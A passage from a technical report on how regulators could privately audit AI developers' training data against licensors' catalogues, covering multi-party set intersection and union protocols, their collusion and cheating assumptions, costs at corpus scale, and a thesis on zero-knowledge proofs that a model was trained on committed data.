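| Title 1, public rows | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| Title 1, private stores | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| Title 2, public rows | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
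| Title 2, private stores | 3 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 23 |

The two totals agree for the title that everyone has. For the other title, the agency's store returns 14 instead of 8, so the totals differ. This happens no matter which party lacks the title or how many do. The real protocol uses much longer numbers, so a wrong total almost never equals the right one by accident.

If the parties published their stores to add them up, anyone could look up a guessed title in the agency's store and public row, and a match would show that the agency had the title. Swapping hashes has the same weakness. Ling and colleagues therefore have the parties combine their stores without revealing them. The parties hold pieces of a secret multiplier, Δ, and a random mask, V, but no party knows either in full.

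Let S be the sum of the public rows and T the sum of the stores. The parties compute on their pieces so that the developer gets W = Δ·S + V and the regulator gets W′ = Δ·T + V. Each looks random by itself, but both return the same number for a title that everyone has.

The developer and regulator finish by running an OPRF on the numbers they have just looked up, instead of on the titles. The regulator gets a label for each title on its approved list, and the developer gets one for each title on its declared list. The developer adds random dummy labels to reach an agreed total, shuffles all the labels and sends them to the regulator. Any label that the regulator recognises belongs to a title on all four lists. The dummies let a developer hide the size of its list, as xAI wants to, by agreeing on a total above the true number.

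A false match in an audit could lead to a false accusation. For parties who follow the rules, Ling and colleagues chose labels long enough that the chance of any two matching by accident during a run is at most about one in a trillion.

The protocol also suits audits with many small licensors. If the organisers expect at most t parties to collude, only t + 1 parties need to join the computationally intensive shared multiplication. The others mask their stores with random numbers that cancel out in the final sum. Comparing lists of a million titles per party then takes seconds on a fast local network, not counting preparatory work. Ling and colleagues tested the protocol on synthetic data and propose using it to coordinate responses to software vulnerabilities.

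### When a party breaks the rules

The version described so far has only semi-honest security. A dishonest agency could submit its public row as its private store. This store would return the right value for every title in existence, so the agency would appear to have agreed to all of them. A developer could use the same trick to pass an inclusion check for titles it never used.

In the version with malicious security, the publisher, agency and developer must each register their titles with the regulator, without revealing them, through another OPRF for which the regulator holds the key. For each title, the party receives a number that it must add to the value in its store. The regulator can later subtract these numbers for the titles on its own list. If a party never registered a title, the subtraction leaves an error and the title doesn't match. The OPRF also limits how many titles each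 party can register, which stops a party from claiming to have every title.

Ling and colleagues add three more protections. The parties commit to the random seeds for their public rows before revealing them, so no party can choose its seed after seeing the others'. They attach authentication codes to the secret pieces, which expose any later change. They fix all their inputs before the developer receives W or the regulator receives W′. If any check fails, the run stops without a result. A dishonest developer could stall by making checks fail, so a regulator would need a rule for runs that keep failing.

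The protocol does not prevent a party from entering a false list of the permitted length. A dishonest sender can also hide true matches by leaving labels out of its last message. This gives a developer acting as sender little extra ability to cheat, since it could have left the same titles off its list at the start. Leaving out labels would matter more if the developer had committed to its list in advance.

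### Keeping the sender and receiver apart

The security proof also depends on the sender and receiver not colluding. The protocol tolerates any other coalition. Either the developer or the regulator could conspire with the agency without exposing more of the publisher's list than the agreed result.

If the developer and the regulator collude, however, they can remove the mask, because W and W′ contain the same one. Subtracting one from the other leaves Δ·(S − T). In the semi-honest version, looking up a title from the developer's list in this difference gives zero if the publisher and the agency both have the title, and almost certainly a nonzero value otherwise. The developer and the regulator could therefore check the whole declared list against the clients' lists, including titles that the regulator never entered.

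Other multi-party protocols make similar assumptions. Feng and colleagues assume that the party who receives the result colludes with nobody, and describe this as standard in the field. In Su and Chen's protocol, every party splits its list into two random-looking shares and gives one to each of two designated parties, who do the computing for everyone. If those two pooled their shares, they could reconstruct all the lists.

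For software vulnerabilities, Ling and colleagues suggest a supplier or industry coordinator as sender and a national authority as receiver. They would keep the two apart through separate administration, legal duties, access controls and audits. A training-data audit could use this arrangement or assign the roles differently.

| Sender | Receiver | Clients | Why the sender and receiver might collude | Whose list is at risk |
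|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Regulator | Licensors | The regulator may be able to demand the developer's records | Licensors' |
| Licensor | Regulator | Developer, other licensors | Licensors complain to regulators and supply them with evidence | Developer's and other licensors' |
| Developer | Licensor | Regulator, other licensors | They do business with each other | Other licensors' and regulator's |
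| Licensor | Another licensor | Developer, regulator | They may share an owner, a lawyer or a lawsuit | Developer's and regulator's |

It is probably best for the developer to be the sender and the regulator the receiver, because they have opposing interests and the regulator has little use for the licensors' catalogues. However, a regulator with powers of inspection could obtain W lawfully, without any conspiracy. The audit rules could require the developer to delete W after each run and forbid the regulator to ask for it.

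Two licensors should not hold both roles, because they would each want to see the developer's list and the developer would have good reason to refuse to take part. Making the developer the receiver would defeat the purpose of the audit, because only the receiver gets the result and everyone else would have to trust the developer's account of it.

If no two parties can be trusted not to collude, the organisers could choose a different protocol. According to Ling and colleagues, a 2024 design by Wu and others is secure against any coalition but assumes that everyone follows the protocol. A 2021 design by Nevo and others protects against parties who deviate from the protocol, but not against every coalition.

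### Results that reveal less than the matching titles

The 2004 protocol by Freedman and colleagues needs only a small change to return the number of matching titles instead of the titles themselves. The server computes an encryption of r·P(y) instead of r·P(y) + y, so every match decrypts to zero, and the client counts the zeros without learning which titles matched.

Ling and colleagues offer three variants of their multi-party protocol:

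- **Cardinality** gives the receiver only the number of matching items.
- **Threshold** gives the receiver the matching items if there are at least an agreed number of them, and nothing otherwise. A regulator could use it to ignore a few stray matches and get the titles only when there are, say, a hundred.
- **Sum** adds up values that the sender has attached to its items. If a licensor is the sender and attaches a price to each title, the receiver learns the total price of the matching titles. Earlier sum protocols also revealed how many items matched.

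In all three variants, the sender and receiver arrange their items in tables and feed the comparison results into a separate two-party computation, which releases only the agreed output.

These variants have been proved secure only in the semi-honest model. The receiver's table makes stronger proofs difficult. Each item can go in one of three places, depending on where the other items are, so learning one item's position can reveal something about the rest of the list, which a dishonest party could exploit. The parties would also need a way to check that the tables contain the same items as the lists they entered earlier. Su and Chen say their own design, which can compute counts and sums, would be easy to extend to catch parties who break the rules, but they too work in the semi-honest model.

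A regulator that expects cheating would therefore have to use Ling and colleagues' main protocol and receive the matching titles, even if it needed only a count. It could publish the count and keep the titles confidential, but the developer would have to trust it to do so.

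## Which set comparison answers which claim, and what it costs

Multi-party private set intersection (MPSI) returns only the items on every party's list. This works for a novel that needs permission from both a publisher and a literary agency. More commonly, though, a developer has licences from dozens of publishers, each for different books. No book is on all the publishers' lists, so their intersection is empty even if the developer licensed everything it used. The audit instead needs to check that each source is on at least one licensor's list, which takes a different computation.

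### A worked example

Suppose a developer declares eight sources, D = {a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h}. Licensor 1 confirms that it licensed L₁ = {a, b, c}, and licensor 2 confirms L₂ = {d, e, f}. The regulator's approved list is A = {a, b, c, d, e, g, x, y}. If all four parties enter their lists in MPSI, the result is empty, because the two licensors have no source in common. A regulator that took this to mean the developer had no licences would be wrong about six of the eight sources.

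The parties should first pool the licensors' lists into their union, L = L₁ ∪ L₂ = {a, b, c, d, e, f}. Intersecting L with the other two lists gives D ∩ L ∩ A = {a, b, c, d, e}. These five sources pass, and the other three fail for different reasons.

| Source | On the declared list | Licensor | On the approved list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Yes | Licensor 1 | Yes | Pass |
| d, e | Yes | Licensor 2 | Yes | Pass |
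| f | Yes | Licensor 2 | No | Licensed but unapproved |
| g | Yes | None | Yes | Approved but unlicensed |
| h | Yes | None | No | Neither |
| x, y | No | None | Yes | Not relevant, as the developer does not claim to have used them |

Source g is not necessarily a violation, since it could be a collection of nineteenth-century novels, which nobody has to license. The regulator would have to decide beforehand how to treat such sources. It could, for example, add a list of public-domain works to the pool.

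Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)*, describe the same limitation in federated learning. They wanted to remove texts that more than one device held, but a single run of MPSI would have found the texts that all the devices held and missed those that only two or three held.

### Which computation tests which claim

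In the table below, N is again a set of named items, and F is a list of items the developer says it avoided. All the tests apply only to the declared list.

| Claim | What the parties compute | The claim holds if | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion of N | D ∩ N | It has as many items as N | For N = {a, x}, 1 of 2: fails |
| Containment in the approved list | D ∩ A | It has as many items as D | 6 of 8: fails |
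| Containment in the pooled licences | D ∩ L | It has as many items as D | 6 of 8: fails |
| Containment in both | D ∩ L ∩ A | It has as many items as D | 5 of 8: fails |
| Exclusion of F | D ∩ F | It is empty | For F = {h, z}, 1 match: fails |

The containment tests work because an intersection with D can't contain anything outside D. If the intersection has as many items as D, it must equal D. The regulator therefore needs only a count and doesn't have to see which sources matched.

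Separate counts are not enough if the developer has to meet two conditions at once. In the example, six of the eight declared sources are approved and six are licensed, but they are not the same six. The regulator could work out from these counts that at least four sources (6 + 6 − 8) and at most six meet both conditions, but it would need the combined computation to learn that the number is five.

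The regulator also has to know the true length of D. In the protocol of Ling and colleagues, a developer can hide that length by adding dummy items. If it padded its list to ten, the regulator would see six matches out of ten and could not tell unapproved sources from dummies. The parties could instead count the declared sources that are missing from the approved list, written D \ A. The claim holds if the count is zero. In the example the count is two, because f and h are missing. Ordinary MPSI can't compute this difference, though more general protocols can.

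### Comparing two lists at a time

The simplest approach with many licensors is to run a two-party comparison between the developer and each of the other parties. Licensor 1 gets {a, b, c}, licensor 2 gets {d, e, f} and the regulator gets {a, b, c, d, e, g}. If the licensors pass their results to the regulator, it can reconstruct almost the whole table. If it also knows that D has eight items, it can tell that one source is on nobody's list, but not that the source is h.

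This arrangement lets licensors join at different times, and one failed run doesn't hold up the rest. But the regulator learns which licensor licensed what, and sees f, which was not on its own list. The developer could also enter a different list in each run, leaving out whatever that licensor would object to. Preventing this would require the developer to commit to one list at the start and prove in every run that it was using that list.

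The licensors might prefer to report only counts, but adding up the counts can produce a false pass. Suppose licensor 2 also has rights in a and b, so that its list is {a, b, d, e, f}. Licensor 1 then reports three matches and licensor 2 reports five. Because the regulator counts a and b twice, the total is eight, the same as the length of the declared list, even though nobody licensed g or h.

### Pooling the licensors' lists

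Private set union combines several parties' lists without counting shared items twice. One party, the leader, receives the combined list without learning who supplied which item. *Breaking Free* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this with three parties. The second party contributes only the items missing from the leader's list, and the third contributes only the items that neither of the others has, so each item appears once. The parties split the contributions into random-looking pieces and shuffle them before the leader puts them back together, so the order of the items reveals nothing.

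In an audit, the regulator could lead and enter only dummies. It would receive the union, {a, b, c, d, e, f}, and could then run a comparison with the developer. If there are only two licensors, neither should lead, because it could subtract its own list from the union and see which remaining items are its competitor's.

Liu and Gao's earlier union protocol was secure only if the leader colluded with nobody. Dong and colleagues removed this condition but still assume that everyone follows the protocol. The larger drawback for licensors is that the leader sees the whole pooled catalogue, including any titles the developer never declared.

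The same group found a way to use the union without revealing it. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how parties can compute any combination of intersections, unions and differences so that the leader learns only the final result. In one example, a social services organisation wants to know which people on welfare have cancer. Several hospitals hold lists of cancer patients, and the organisation needs to compare the welfare rolls with the union of those lists without seeing the union itself. With licensors in place of the hospitals and the approved list in place of the welfare rolls, this is nearly the audit in the worked example, which adds only the condition that the developer declared the source.

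With the regulator as leader, the parties test each item on the approved list against the other lists. Each test produces a number that is zero if the item is on the list and random if it is not. Nobody sees the number, because each party holds only a random-looking share of it. The parties add two numbers to check that an item meets both conditions, since the sum is zero if both numbers are zero and almost certainly not otherwise. They multiply the numbers to check that it meets at least one, since the product is zero if either number is zero. The table shows invented values for four of the regulator's items.

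| Item | Test against D | Test against L₁ | Test against L₂ | Product for the two licensors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| x | 6 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 24 |

The parties multiply each total by another random number and give the regulator their shares of the result. The regulator adds the shares and looks for zeros. It learns that a and e pass, but not which licensor confirmed them. It also can't tell that g failed because it had no licence, while x failed because the developer never declared it. The regulator tests only its own items, which don't include sources f and h.

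The parties can also combine the two kinds of permission. If a novel needs the consent of both a publisher and an agency, while a newspaper can license its own articles, the parties can take the union of the newspaper's list and the intersection of the other two.

This method is secure against any coalition of parties, so it doesn't depend on keeping a sender and receiver apart. But it is secure only in the semi-honest model, so a dishonest licensor or developer could tamper with the calculation. Multiplying shared numbers also takes more communication than adding them, so each extra licensor increases the communication needed. Earlier general methods were much slower. According to Dong and colleagues, a 2012 design by Blanton and Aguiar took 24.8 seconds to find the intersection or union of three lists of about 2,000 items.

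A regulator could also consider "quorum" PSI, which returns the leader's items that at least a given number of other parties hold. Ling and colleagues credit a version to Chandran and others, who assume that most parties are honest. But a quorum treats all the other parties alike, so if the regulator asked for items on at least two other lists, it would receive a book that both licensors had licensed but the developer had not declared.

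### Comparing groups

Abadi and colleagues developed another variant, group PSI, for their work on duplicates. It divides the parties into two groups and gives each party the items it shares with each member of the other group. The developer could form one group and the licensors the other. The protocol can also return results to only one group, so each licensor could learn which of its titles the developer declared while the developer learned nothing.

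A separate computer helps with the matching. In the faster version of group PSI, each pair of parties from opposite groups agrees on a secret key and uses it to encrypt their items. The helper looks for identical encrypted items and sends them back to the parties that submitted them. This shows how many items each pair has in common without revealing the items to the helper. The other version uses an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF), for which the helper holds the key, and reveals only the length of each list to the helper. Both versions assume that the helper colludes with nobody and that all parties follow the rules.

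The definition of group PSI also assumes that members of the same group have no items in common, but licensors often do. In the OPRF version, the helper uses the same key for everyone and each party sends its labels to the whole opposite group. A developer that received the same label from two licensors would therefore learn that their catalogues overlapped.

Abadi and colleagues' full protocol, EP-MPD, avoids this by removing duplicates in stages. With eight parties, the parties first compare lists in four pairs, and one member of each pair deletes the items they share. Pairs are then compared with pairs, and finally one group of four with the other. At the end, every item is on exactly one list. For 256 parties, this takes 255 runs of group PSI, while comparing every pair would take 32,640 two-party runs. Licensors could use EP-MPD before an audit so that their counts can be safely added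 up, but each would learn which competitor also had rights in a shared title.

### What counts as an item

All these protocols compare strings of characters, and the parties have to decide what each string stands for. A list of domains might have a few thousand items, while a list of passages from the same websites could have billions.

| Item | Possible identifier | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
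|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Website address in a standard form | Both lists name the same site | Which pages the developer took, and whether the licence covers them |
| Dataset | Name, version and a hash of the files | Both lists name the same version of the collection | Whether the dataset's creator had rights to everything in it |
| Work | ISBN, or DOI for an article | Both lists name the same book or article | Which copy the developer used, and how much of it |
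| Document | Hash of the text in a standard format | Both parties have the same text | Where the developer's copy came from |
| Passage | Hash of, say, 50 consecutive words | Both parties have a text with those words | Whether the passage came from this work or from a quotation |

A match between domains is weak evidence of a licence. A newspaper's website may carry articles from a news agency, photographs by freelancers and comments from readers, which the newspaper may have no right to license. Its agreement with the developer might also cover only articles published after 2015. If both sides enter the newspaper's domain, the entries match regardless of which pages the developer collected.

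Identifiers for works are more precise but can miss matches. The hardback, paperback and electronic editions of a novel normally have different ISBNs, so if a publisher enters one and the developer enters another, they won't match. The parties could first convert all three ISBNs to a single number for the work, but they would need a shared catalogue.

Hashes of documents don't need a catalogue, because each party can compute them from its own files, but both parties must extract the text in the same way. If one removes page numbers and the other keeps them, the hashes of the same novel will differ. Passages are less sensitive to such differences, since a change on one page affects only the passages that include it, but some passages occur in many unrelated places. Abadi and colleagues cite a study of C4, a large collection of web pages, which found one 61-word sequence repeated 61,036 times.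 A match on such a sequence is almost no evidence of where the text came from. Since a set contains each item only once, PSI would also not show how many times the developer's model was trained on it.

The best choice of item depends on the claim. Broad items such as domains make a containment test too lenient, because one licensed page can make the whole site look licensed. They make an exclusion test too strict, because a developer that used only a newspaper's free press releases would still match the newspaper's domain. Narrow items such as document hashes make containment tests too strict and exclusion tests too lenient, because a trivial difference in formatting can make a licensed text fail the first and a forbidden text pass the second. A cautious regulator could use document hashes to test containment and domains to test exclusion, so that most mistakes would lead to further questions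 instead of a false pass.

### What the protocols cost

Longer items add little work because, as Dong and colleagues note, parties can hash their items to short strings before an intersection. Apart from the hashing, comparing whole novels takes no more work than comparing titles. The strings must be long enough that different items don't get the same hash. By their formula, with the usual safety margin, 15 parties with ten billion items each would need 111 bits, or 14 bytes, per item.

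The number of items matters much more. Ling and colleagues tested their protocol with lists of 2¹² (4,096), 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2²⁰ (1,048,576) items per party. The malicious-security figures below are for the version that tolerates up to 14 dishonest parties out of 15, provided the sender and receiver don't collude.

| Protocol | Parties | Items per party | Time | Total data sent | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
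| Ling and colleagues, intersection | 15 | 4,096 | 1.8 s | 12 MB | Malicious |
| Same | 15 | 65,536 | 2.5 s | 124 MB | Malicious |
| Same | 15 | 1,048,576 | 13.1 s | 1.9 GB | Malicious |
| Same, fewer parties | 4 | 1,048,576 | 5.1 s | 446 MB | Malicious |
| Same, weaker security | 15 | 1,048,576 | 6.0 s | 956 MB | Semi-honest |
| Dong and colleagues (2025), intersection | 10 | 1,048,576 | 8.9 s | 738 MB | Semi-honest |
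| Dong and colleagues (2024), union | 3 | 1,048,576 | 4.4 s | Not compared here | Semi-honest |

A publisher with 13,000 titles could therefore take part in an audit lasting a few seconds. For 15 parties with a million items each, protection against cheating roughly doubles the time and data required, which is a reasonable tradeoff in a dispute where one side suspects the other of lying.

These times all exclude preprocessing, in which the parties prepare random numbers in advance, and which can take up much of the total time. Over a fast local network, the 2024 union protocol was 3.9 to 10 times faster than its predecessor excluding preprocessing, but only 1.2 to 7.8 times faster including it.

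The times also depend heavily on the computer. When Ling and colleagues ran the 2025 intersection protocol on their laptop, it took 36 to 40 seconds for ten parties, about four times as long as its designers had reported. The amount of data matched the reported figure to within a megabyte, so it is a better guide than time to what an audit would need. Ling and colleagues also tested their own protocol, which is secure against malicious parties, with 15 parties holding a million items each. It took 69 seconds on a connection of 400 megabits per second and 114 seconds at 200 megabits per second.

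EP-MPD is much slower, partly because its task is larger. Abadi and colleagues tested it with up to 50 parties, each with 2¹⁹ (524,288) items, of which 30% were duplicates.

| Parties | EP-MPD, faster version | EP-MPD, OPRF version | Two-party PSI between every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 162 s | 1,530 s | 617 s |
| 30 | 506 s | 4,596 s | 5,891 s |
| 50 | 1,160 s | 7,653 s | 15,974 s |

In the experiments, all the parties ran on one machine, and the running time is an estimate of how long the work would take if they ran in parallel. The items were 32-bit numbers, which have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a corpus of ten billion documents would need longer numbers.

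EP-MPD's advantage over two-party PSI would disappear in most audits. With 50 parties, comparing every pair takes 1,225 two-party runs, averaging about 13 seconds each. A single developer has to compare its list with only 49 others, which would take less than 11 minutes at the same speed, compared with 19 minutes for the faster version of EP-MPD. EP-MPD makes more sense if the licensors need to find duplicates among themselves.

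### Scaling up to a whole corpus

A million items is enough for titles or domains, but not for the documents in a large web corpus. RedPajama-V2, an open collection of web text that Together AI released in 2023, has over 100 billion documents before filtering. Developers of leading commercial models rarely say exactly how many documents are in their training data.

For ten billion documents, the million-item result for 15 parties has to be multiplied by about 9,500. The malicious protocol would then take about 35 hours and send 18 terabytes of data. At the speed measured on the 200-megabit connection, it would take nearly 13 days. This is an extrapolation, since Ling and colleagues tested nothing larger than 2²⁰ items per party. It assumes that time and data grow in proportion to the number of items, and it ignores several things:

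- The parties would need to preprocess random numbers on the same scale.
- They would need far more memory. Ten billion of the protocol's labels would take up about 240 gigabytes, fifteen times the memory of the laptop in the tests.
- The developer would first have to extract and hash the text of every document in the agreed format.
- If a check failed partway through, the parties would have to start again.
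- The protocol's other limits would remain: the sender and receiver must not collude, and the regulator receives the matching items, not just a count.

The parties could ease the memory problem by splitting their lists into batches by the first few digits of each hash. Identical documents have identical hashes, so they would always fall into the same batch. Each batch could contain about a million items, and the parties could run many batches at once on separate computers. They would have to pad the batches to a fixed size so that the number of items in each revealed nothing.

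Lists of very different lengths would remain a problem. In the tests, every party had the same number of items, but an audit might compare a developer's ten billion documents with a small press's 13,000 books. The multi-party protocol adds together stores of equal length, so the press would have to build and send a store as large as everyone else's. Its share of the 18 terabytes would be more than one terabyte. A small licensor would do better with a two-party protocol designed for lists of unequal length, or could give its list to a collecting society that took part for many publishers.

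Comparing passages would increase the numbers again. A 100,000-word novel contains 99,951 overlapping 50-word passages, so the publisher's 13,000 titles would become about 1.3 billion items. If the developer's ten billion documents averaged 1,000 words, they would contain nearly ten trillion passages. By the same extrapolation, comparing the two sets would take almost four years on the test laptop and send 17 petabytes of data.

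The parties could reduce this by keeping only passages whose hashes end in three zeros. About one passage in a thousand would qualify, and both sides would keep the same ones without consulting each other. The developer would be back to roughly ten billion items, and a typical novel would still have about a hundred passages on the list. A copied chapter would probably produce a few matches, but a copied page could easily produce none.

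## The case for proving that the model was trained on a committed dataset

Private set intersection (PSI) gives a regulator a result that the regulator can't prove to anyone else. If a court later asks about the audit, the regulator can show a list of matching titles, but the court has only the regulator's word that the protocol produced them. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2026) argues that PSI is therefore the wrong tool for certifying where training data came from.

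The thesis considers a bank that suspects a fintech company of training a credit-scoring model on stolen customer records. The bank can't hand the records to an auditor without disclosing the data it is trying to protect. Sharma rejects PSI for this case, though it looks suitable, mainly because the protocol leaves no record that an absent third party can verify later and both parties have to be online at the same time to run it. Authorised PSI, in which a judge certifies items before anyone enters them, doesn't help, because nobody certifies the result.

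A third objection is that the comparison doesn't involve the model, so the declared list may not be what the developer trained on. This objection would apply even if PSI left a perfect record.

Both sides can partly answer the first two objections by committing to their lists before running the protocol, as in PICS, and publishing the dated commitments. A court could later order the developer to open its commitment, or to prove in zero knowledge that a disputed title is or isn't on the committed list. The publisher wouldn't need to be online for either. The parties could also sign the result so that neither could disown it, although signatures wouldn't reveal an error or a conspiracy. Committed lists therefore supply part of the missing record, but they don't address the third objection.

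### Proofs of training

A proof of training shows that the model was trained on the committed data. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the developer's computer takes a batch of examples, measures the errors in the model's predictions and adjusts the parameters to reduce those errors. Each step is arithmetic, so the developer can prove in zero knowledge that it did the arithmetic correctly on the committed data.

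Sharma credits the first formal definition to a 2023 paper by Garg and others, who built a proof for logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In a test on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, the proof took up less than 350 megabytes. The prover needed about an hour for the part that depends on the data and up to ten minutes for the final phase, while the verifier needed less than 30 seconds for that phase. The proof grew with every training step, which made long training runs impractical.

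Kaizen, a 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and others, solved that problem by folding the proof of each step into a running proof of all the steps before it. The proof stays at 1.63 megabytes however long the training lasts, and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds. Kaizen also handles neural networks. On VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, the prover needed 15 minutes for each step of 16 images. One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images used in the test would take 3,125 steps, or about 33 days.

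Neither system checks where the committed data came from, so a company could commit to the bank's stolen records, train on them and produce a valid proof that it had trained on the committed data.

### Sharma's protocol

Sharma combines a proof of training with a check of each training record against the data owner's list. In the bank's case, it works as follows:

1. The bank computes a 48-byte commitment to each of its records. It puts these into a zero-knowledge set, a structure that can later prove whether any given item is in it, and publishes a short commitment to the whole set.
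2. Before training, the company commits to its own dataset in two ways. It makes one commitment for each row, using the same calculation as the bank, and one for each column, such as age or credit limit. It publishes all of them.
3. The company trains its model and produces a proof for each step, based on the column commitments.
4. The bank reads the company's row commitments and proves, for each one, that it is or isn't in the bank's set.
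5. The auditor checks the training proofs against the columns and the membership proofs against the rows. It learns which rows of the company's dataset match the bank's records, without seeing any record.

The bank has to publish first. Otherwise, it could copy the company's row commitments into its own set and claim matches for records it had never owned.

The arithmetic in step 3 is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose the model predicts an outcome by multiplying the feature by a weight of 2, and the batch has two records. The first has a feature of 1 and a true outcome of 5, and the second has a feature of 3 and an outcome of 4. The predictions are 2 and 6, so the errors are −3 and 2. Multiplying each error by its feature and adding the results gives the gradient, (−3 × 1) + (2 × 3) = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − (0.1 ÷ 2) × 3 = 1.85. In general, the gradient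 for feature j is

gⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ · eᵢ · xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is feature j of record i, eᵢ is the model's error on that record, and sᵢ is 1 if the record is in the batch and 0 if not.

The auditor can check this sum without seeing its terms. In a method called sumcheck, the company answers a series of random challenges, each of which halves the number of terms in question, until the claim depends on a few values that the auditor can check against the commitments. A false total has a negligible chance of passing. The company derives the challenges by hashing its own earlier messages, so no auditor has to be present. Anyone can check the finished proof years later, which provides the lasting record that Sharma finds missing from PSI.

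The two sides still depend on each other to some extent. After the company publishes its commitments, the bank has to produce a proof for every row in the company's dataset (step 4). The two don't have to be online at the same time, but the audit could go unfinished if the data owner has closed or lost interest.

### How a zero-knowledge set proves absence

It is fairly easy to prove that an item is in a committed set, but harder to prove that an item is absent without revealing the rest of the set. Micali, Rabin and Kilian solved the harder problem in 2003, and Sharma uses their construction.

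The data owner imagines a tree in which every possible item has its own leaf. If each item were three binary digits long, the tree would have eight leaves, from 000 to 111. Sharma's tree has 128 levels and is too large to build in full, so the owner builds only the branches that lead to its own items.

The owner uses two kinds of commitment that look the same to others. It uses binding commitments, which it can open in only one way, on branches that lead to real items. It uses a flexible commitment, which it can later open to any value, wherever it has cut off a branch.

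Suppose the owner's only item is at leaf 010. The commitments at the root and at 0, 01 and 010 are binding, while those at 1, 00 and 011 are flexible. If an auditor asks about 110, the owner opens the flexible commitment at 1 and makes up a branch that ends in an empty leaf. The owner can't make up an empty leaf at 010, because every commitment on the path to it is binding. It also can't falsely claim to have 110, since a proof of membership requires binding commitments along the whole path. The auditor learns only whether the item it asked about is in the set.

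### One check for approved and forbidden lists

An auditor can use the same answers to check that all of a developer's samples are on an approved list, or that none are on a forbidden list. If 997 of 1,000 samples were on the list, the developer would fail either test. The auditor would know which three samples to ask about if the list was an approved one, and which 997 if it was forbidden.

The thesis mixes the two uses. Sharma labels the records in the bank's set "authorized", but treats a match as evidence that the company took them without permission. The mathematics is the same either way, so an auditor would have to state beforehand which kind of list they were using.

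With several licensors, a sample passes a containment test if at least one of them proves that the sample is on its list. The auditor can combine the answers, so the licensors don't have to pool their catalogues. However, the auditor then sees which licensors confirmed each sample.

It is harder to prove that a sample was used in training. The training proof deliberately hides which samples were in each batch, and the membership check covers every sample in the committed dataset. A developer could therefore commit to a licensed novel, never select it for a batch and still appear to have trained on it.

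### Results on credit-card data

Sharma tested the protocol on a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card clients of a Taiwanese bank. Each record has 23 features, such as age, credit limit and past payments, and shows whether the client defaulted the following month. The models were linear regression, which predicts using a weighted sum of the features, and logistic regression. Each has only 24 parameters.

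| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to prove one training step | About 3 seconds |
| Size of the proof for one step | About 80 kilobytes |
| Time to verify one step | About 0.5 seconds |
| Size of the membership proof for one record | About 20 kilobytes |
| Membership time for one record | About 4.5 milliseconds |

The figures for training steps come from a dataset of 256 records, the largest in those measurements. Membership times range from under 4 milliseconds to nearly 8 across experiments. Proofs of absence take longer than proofs of presence, which matters for exclusion tests because most samples should be absent.

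In a separate experiment, Sharma mixed the bank's records with others in a dataset of 4,096 records, varying the bank's share from 5% to 100%. The auditor identified every record correctly. Sharma notes that the experiment included no forged proofs, so it shows that the protocol works when the parties are honest, but the claim that it is secure against dishonest parties rests on the mathematical argument.

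Sharma estimates that all 30,000 records would take about six minutes per step, or ten hours for 100 steps, which is tolerable for a forensic investigation. The membership proofs would add about 600 megabytes.

The protocol would become impractical for datasets much smaller than a web corpus. To hide which records are in the batch, it computes every sum over the whole committed dataset, so a step on a small batch takes as long as a step on all the records. If the time kept growing in proportion to the dataset's size, a single step with ten billion documents would take almost four years, even for a model with 24 parameters. The membership proofs would fill 200 terabytes, and each data owner would have to produce its own set.

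### Two commitments that may not match

Sharma's security argument assumes that the company's row and column commitments contain the same data, but the protocol doesn't prove this. The auditor uses the row commitments to check ownership and the column commitments to check training. A dishonest company could make the column commitments from stolen records and the row commitments from records it had bought legally. The training proof would pass, the ownership check would find no stolen records, and the auditor would clear a model trained on stolen data.

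Without the assumption, the row commitments are just another declared list, and the proof leaves the same gap between that list and the training corpus. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work. The proposed fix, which Sharma hasn't built, would encode the whole table as a single polynomial and check that both kinds of commitment agree on it at a random point.

The training proof has another weakness. To stop the auditor from working out which records are in a batch, the company adds random numbers to the terms of each sum. These numbers are supposed to add up to zero so that the total doesn't change, but the auditor's checks, as Sharma lists them, don't test for this. If the true total were 12 and the random numbers added up to 5, the company could claim 17 and pass. It could claim any gradient this way, including one from training on other data.

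The usual remedy is for the company to commit to its random numbers and its claimed total before it learns a challenge by which it must multiply the random numbers. The company could not predict the challenge, and a false total would pass for only one value of it. Sharma found and fixed a different flaw in the linear regression check, one that would have let the company commit to false errors. A regulator would want independent cryptographers to review the whole protocol before relying on it.

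### Testing for a record one already has

Anyone who holds a record can test whether it is in the developer's dataset, because the row commitments are public and the same record always gives the same 48 bytes. A rival with a copy of a web page could compute the page's commitment using the public parameters and look for it among the developer's commitments, without needing permission and without anyone knowing.

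The row commitments share the weakness of swapping hashes that PSI was designed to remove. For a corpus of books and web pages, they would reveal the sources almost as clearly as a list of titles. Sharma's proof that the protocol is zero-knowledge doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the commitments are already public and shows only that the later proofs reveal nothing more.

Sharma acknowledges that an outsider could test guesses about records with few possible values, and suggests adding random "blinding" to the commitments. But the membership check works only because the bank and the company independently compute the same commitment for the same record. Earlier in the thesis, Sharma explains that randomness would make these commitments differ, so the check would miss real matches. The two sides could perhaps derive the blinding from a key that neither can use alone, as PSI protocols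 do. But they would then have to communicate for every record, which would remove much of the advantage over PSI.

A rights-holder might welcome public row commitments because it could search them for its own works without asking anyone. But it would find only exact copies, so a developer could avoid a match by altering the text before committing to it.

### Endorsement by a government

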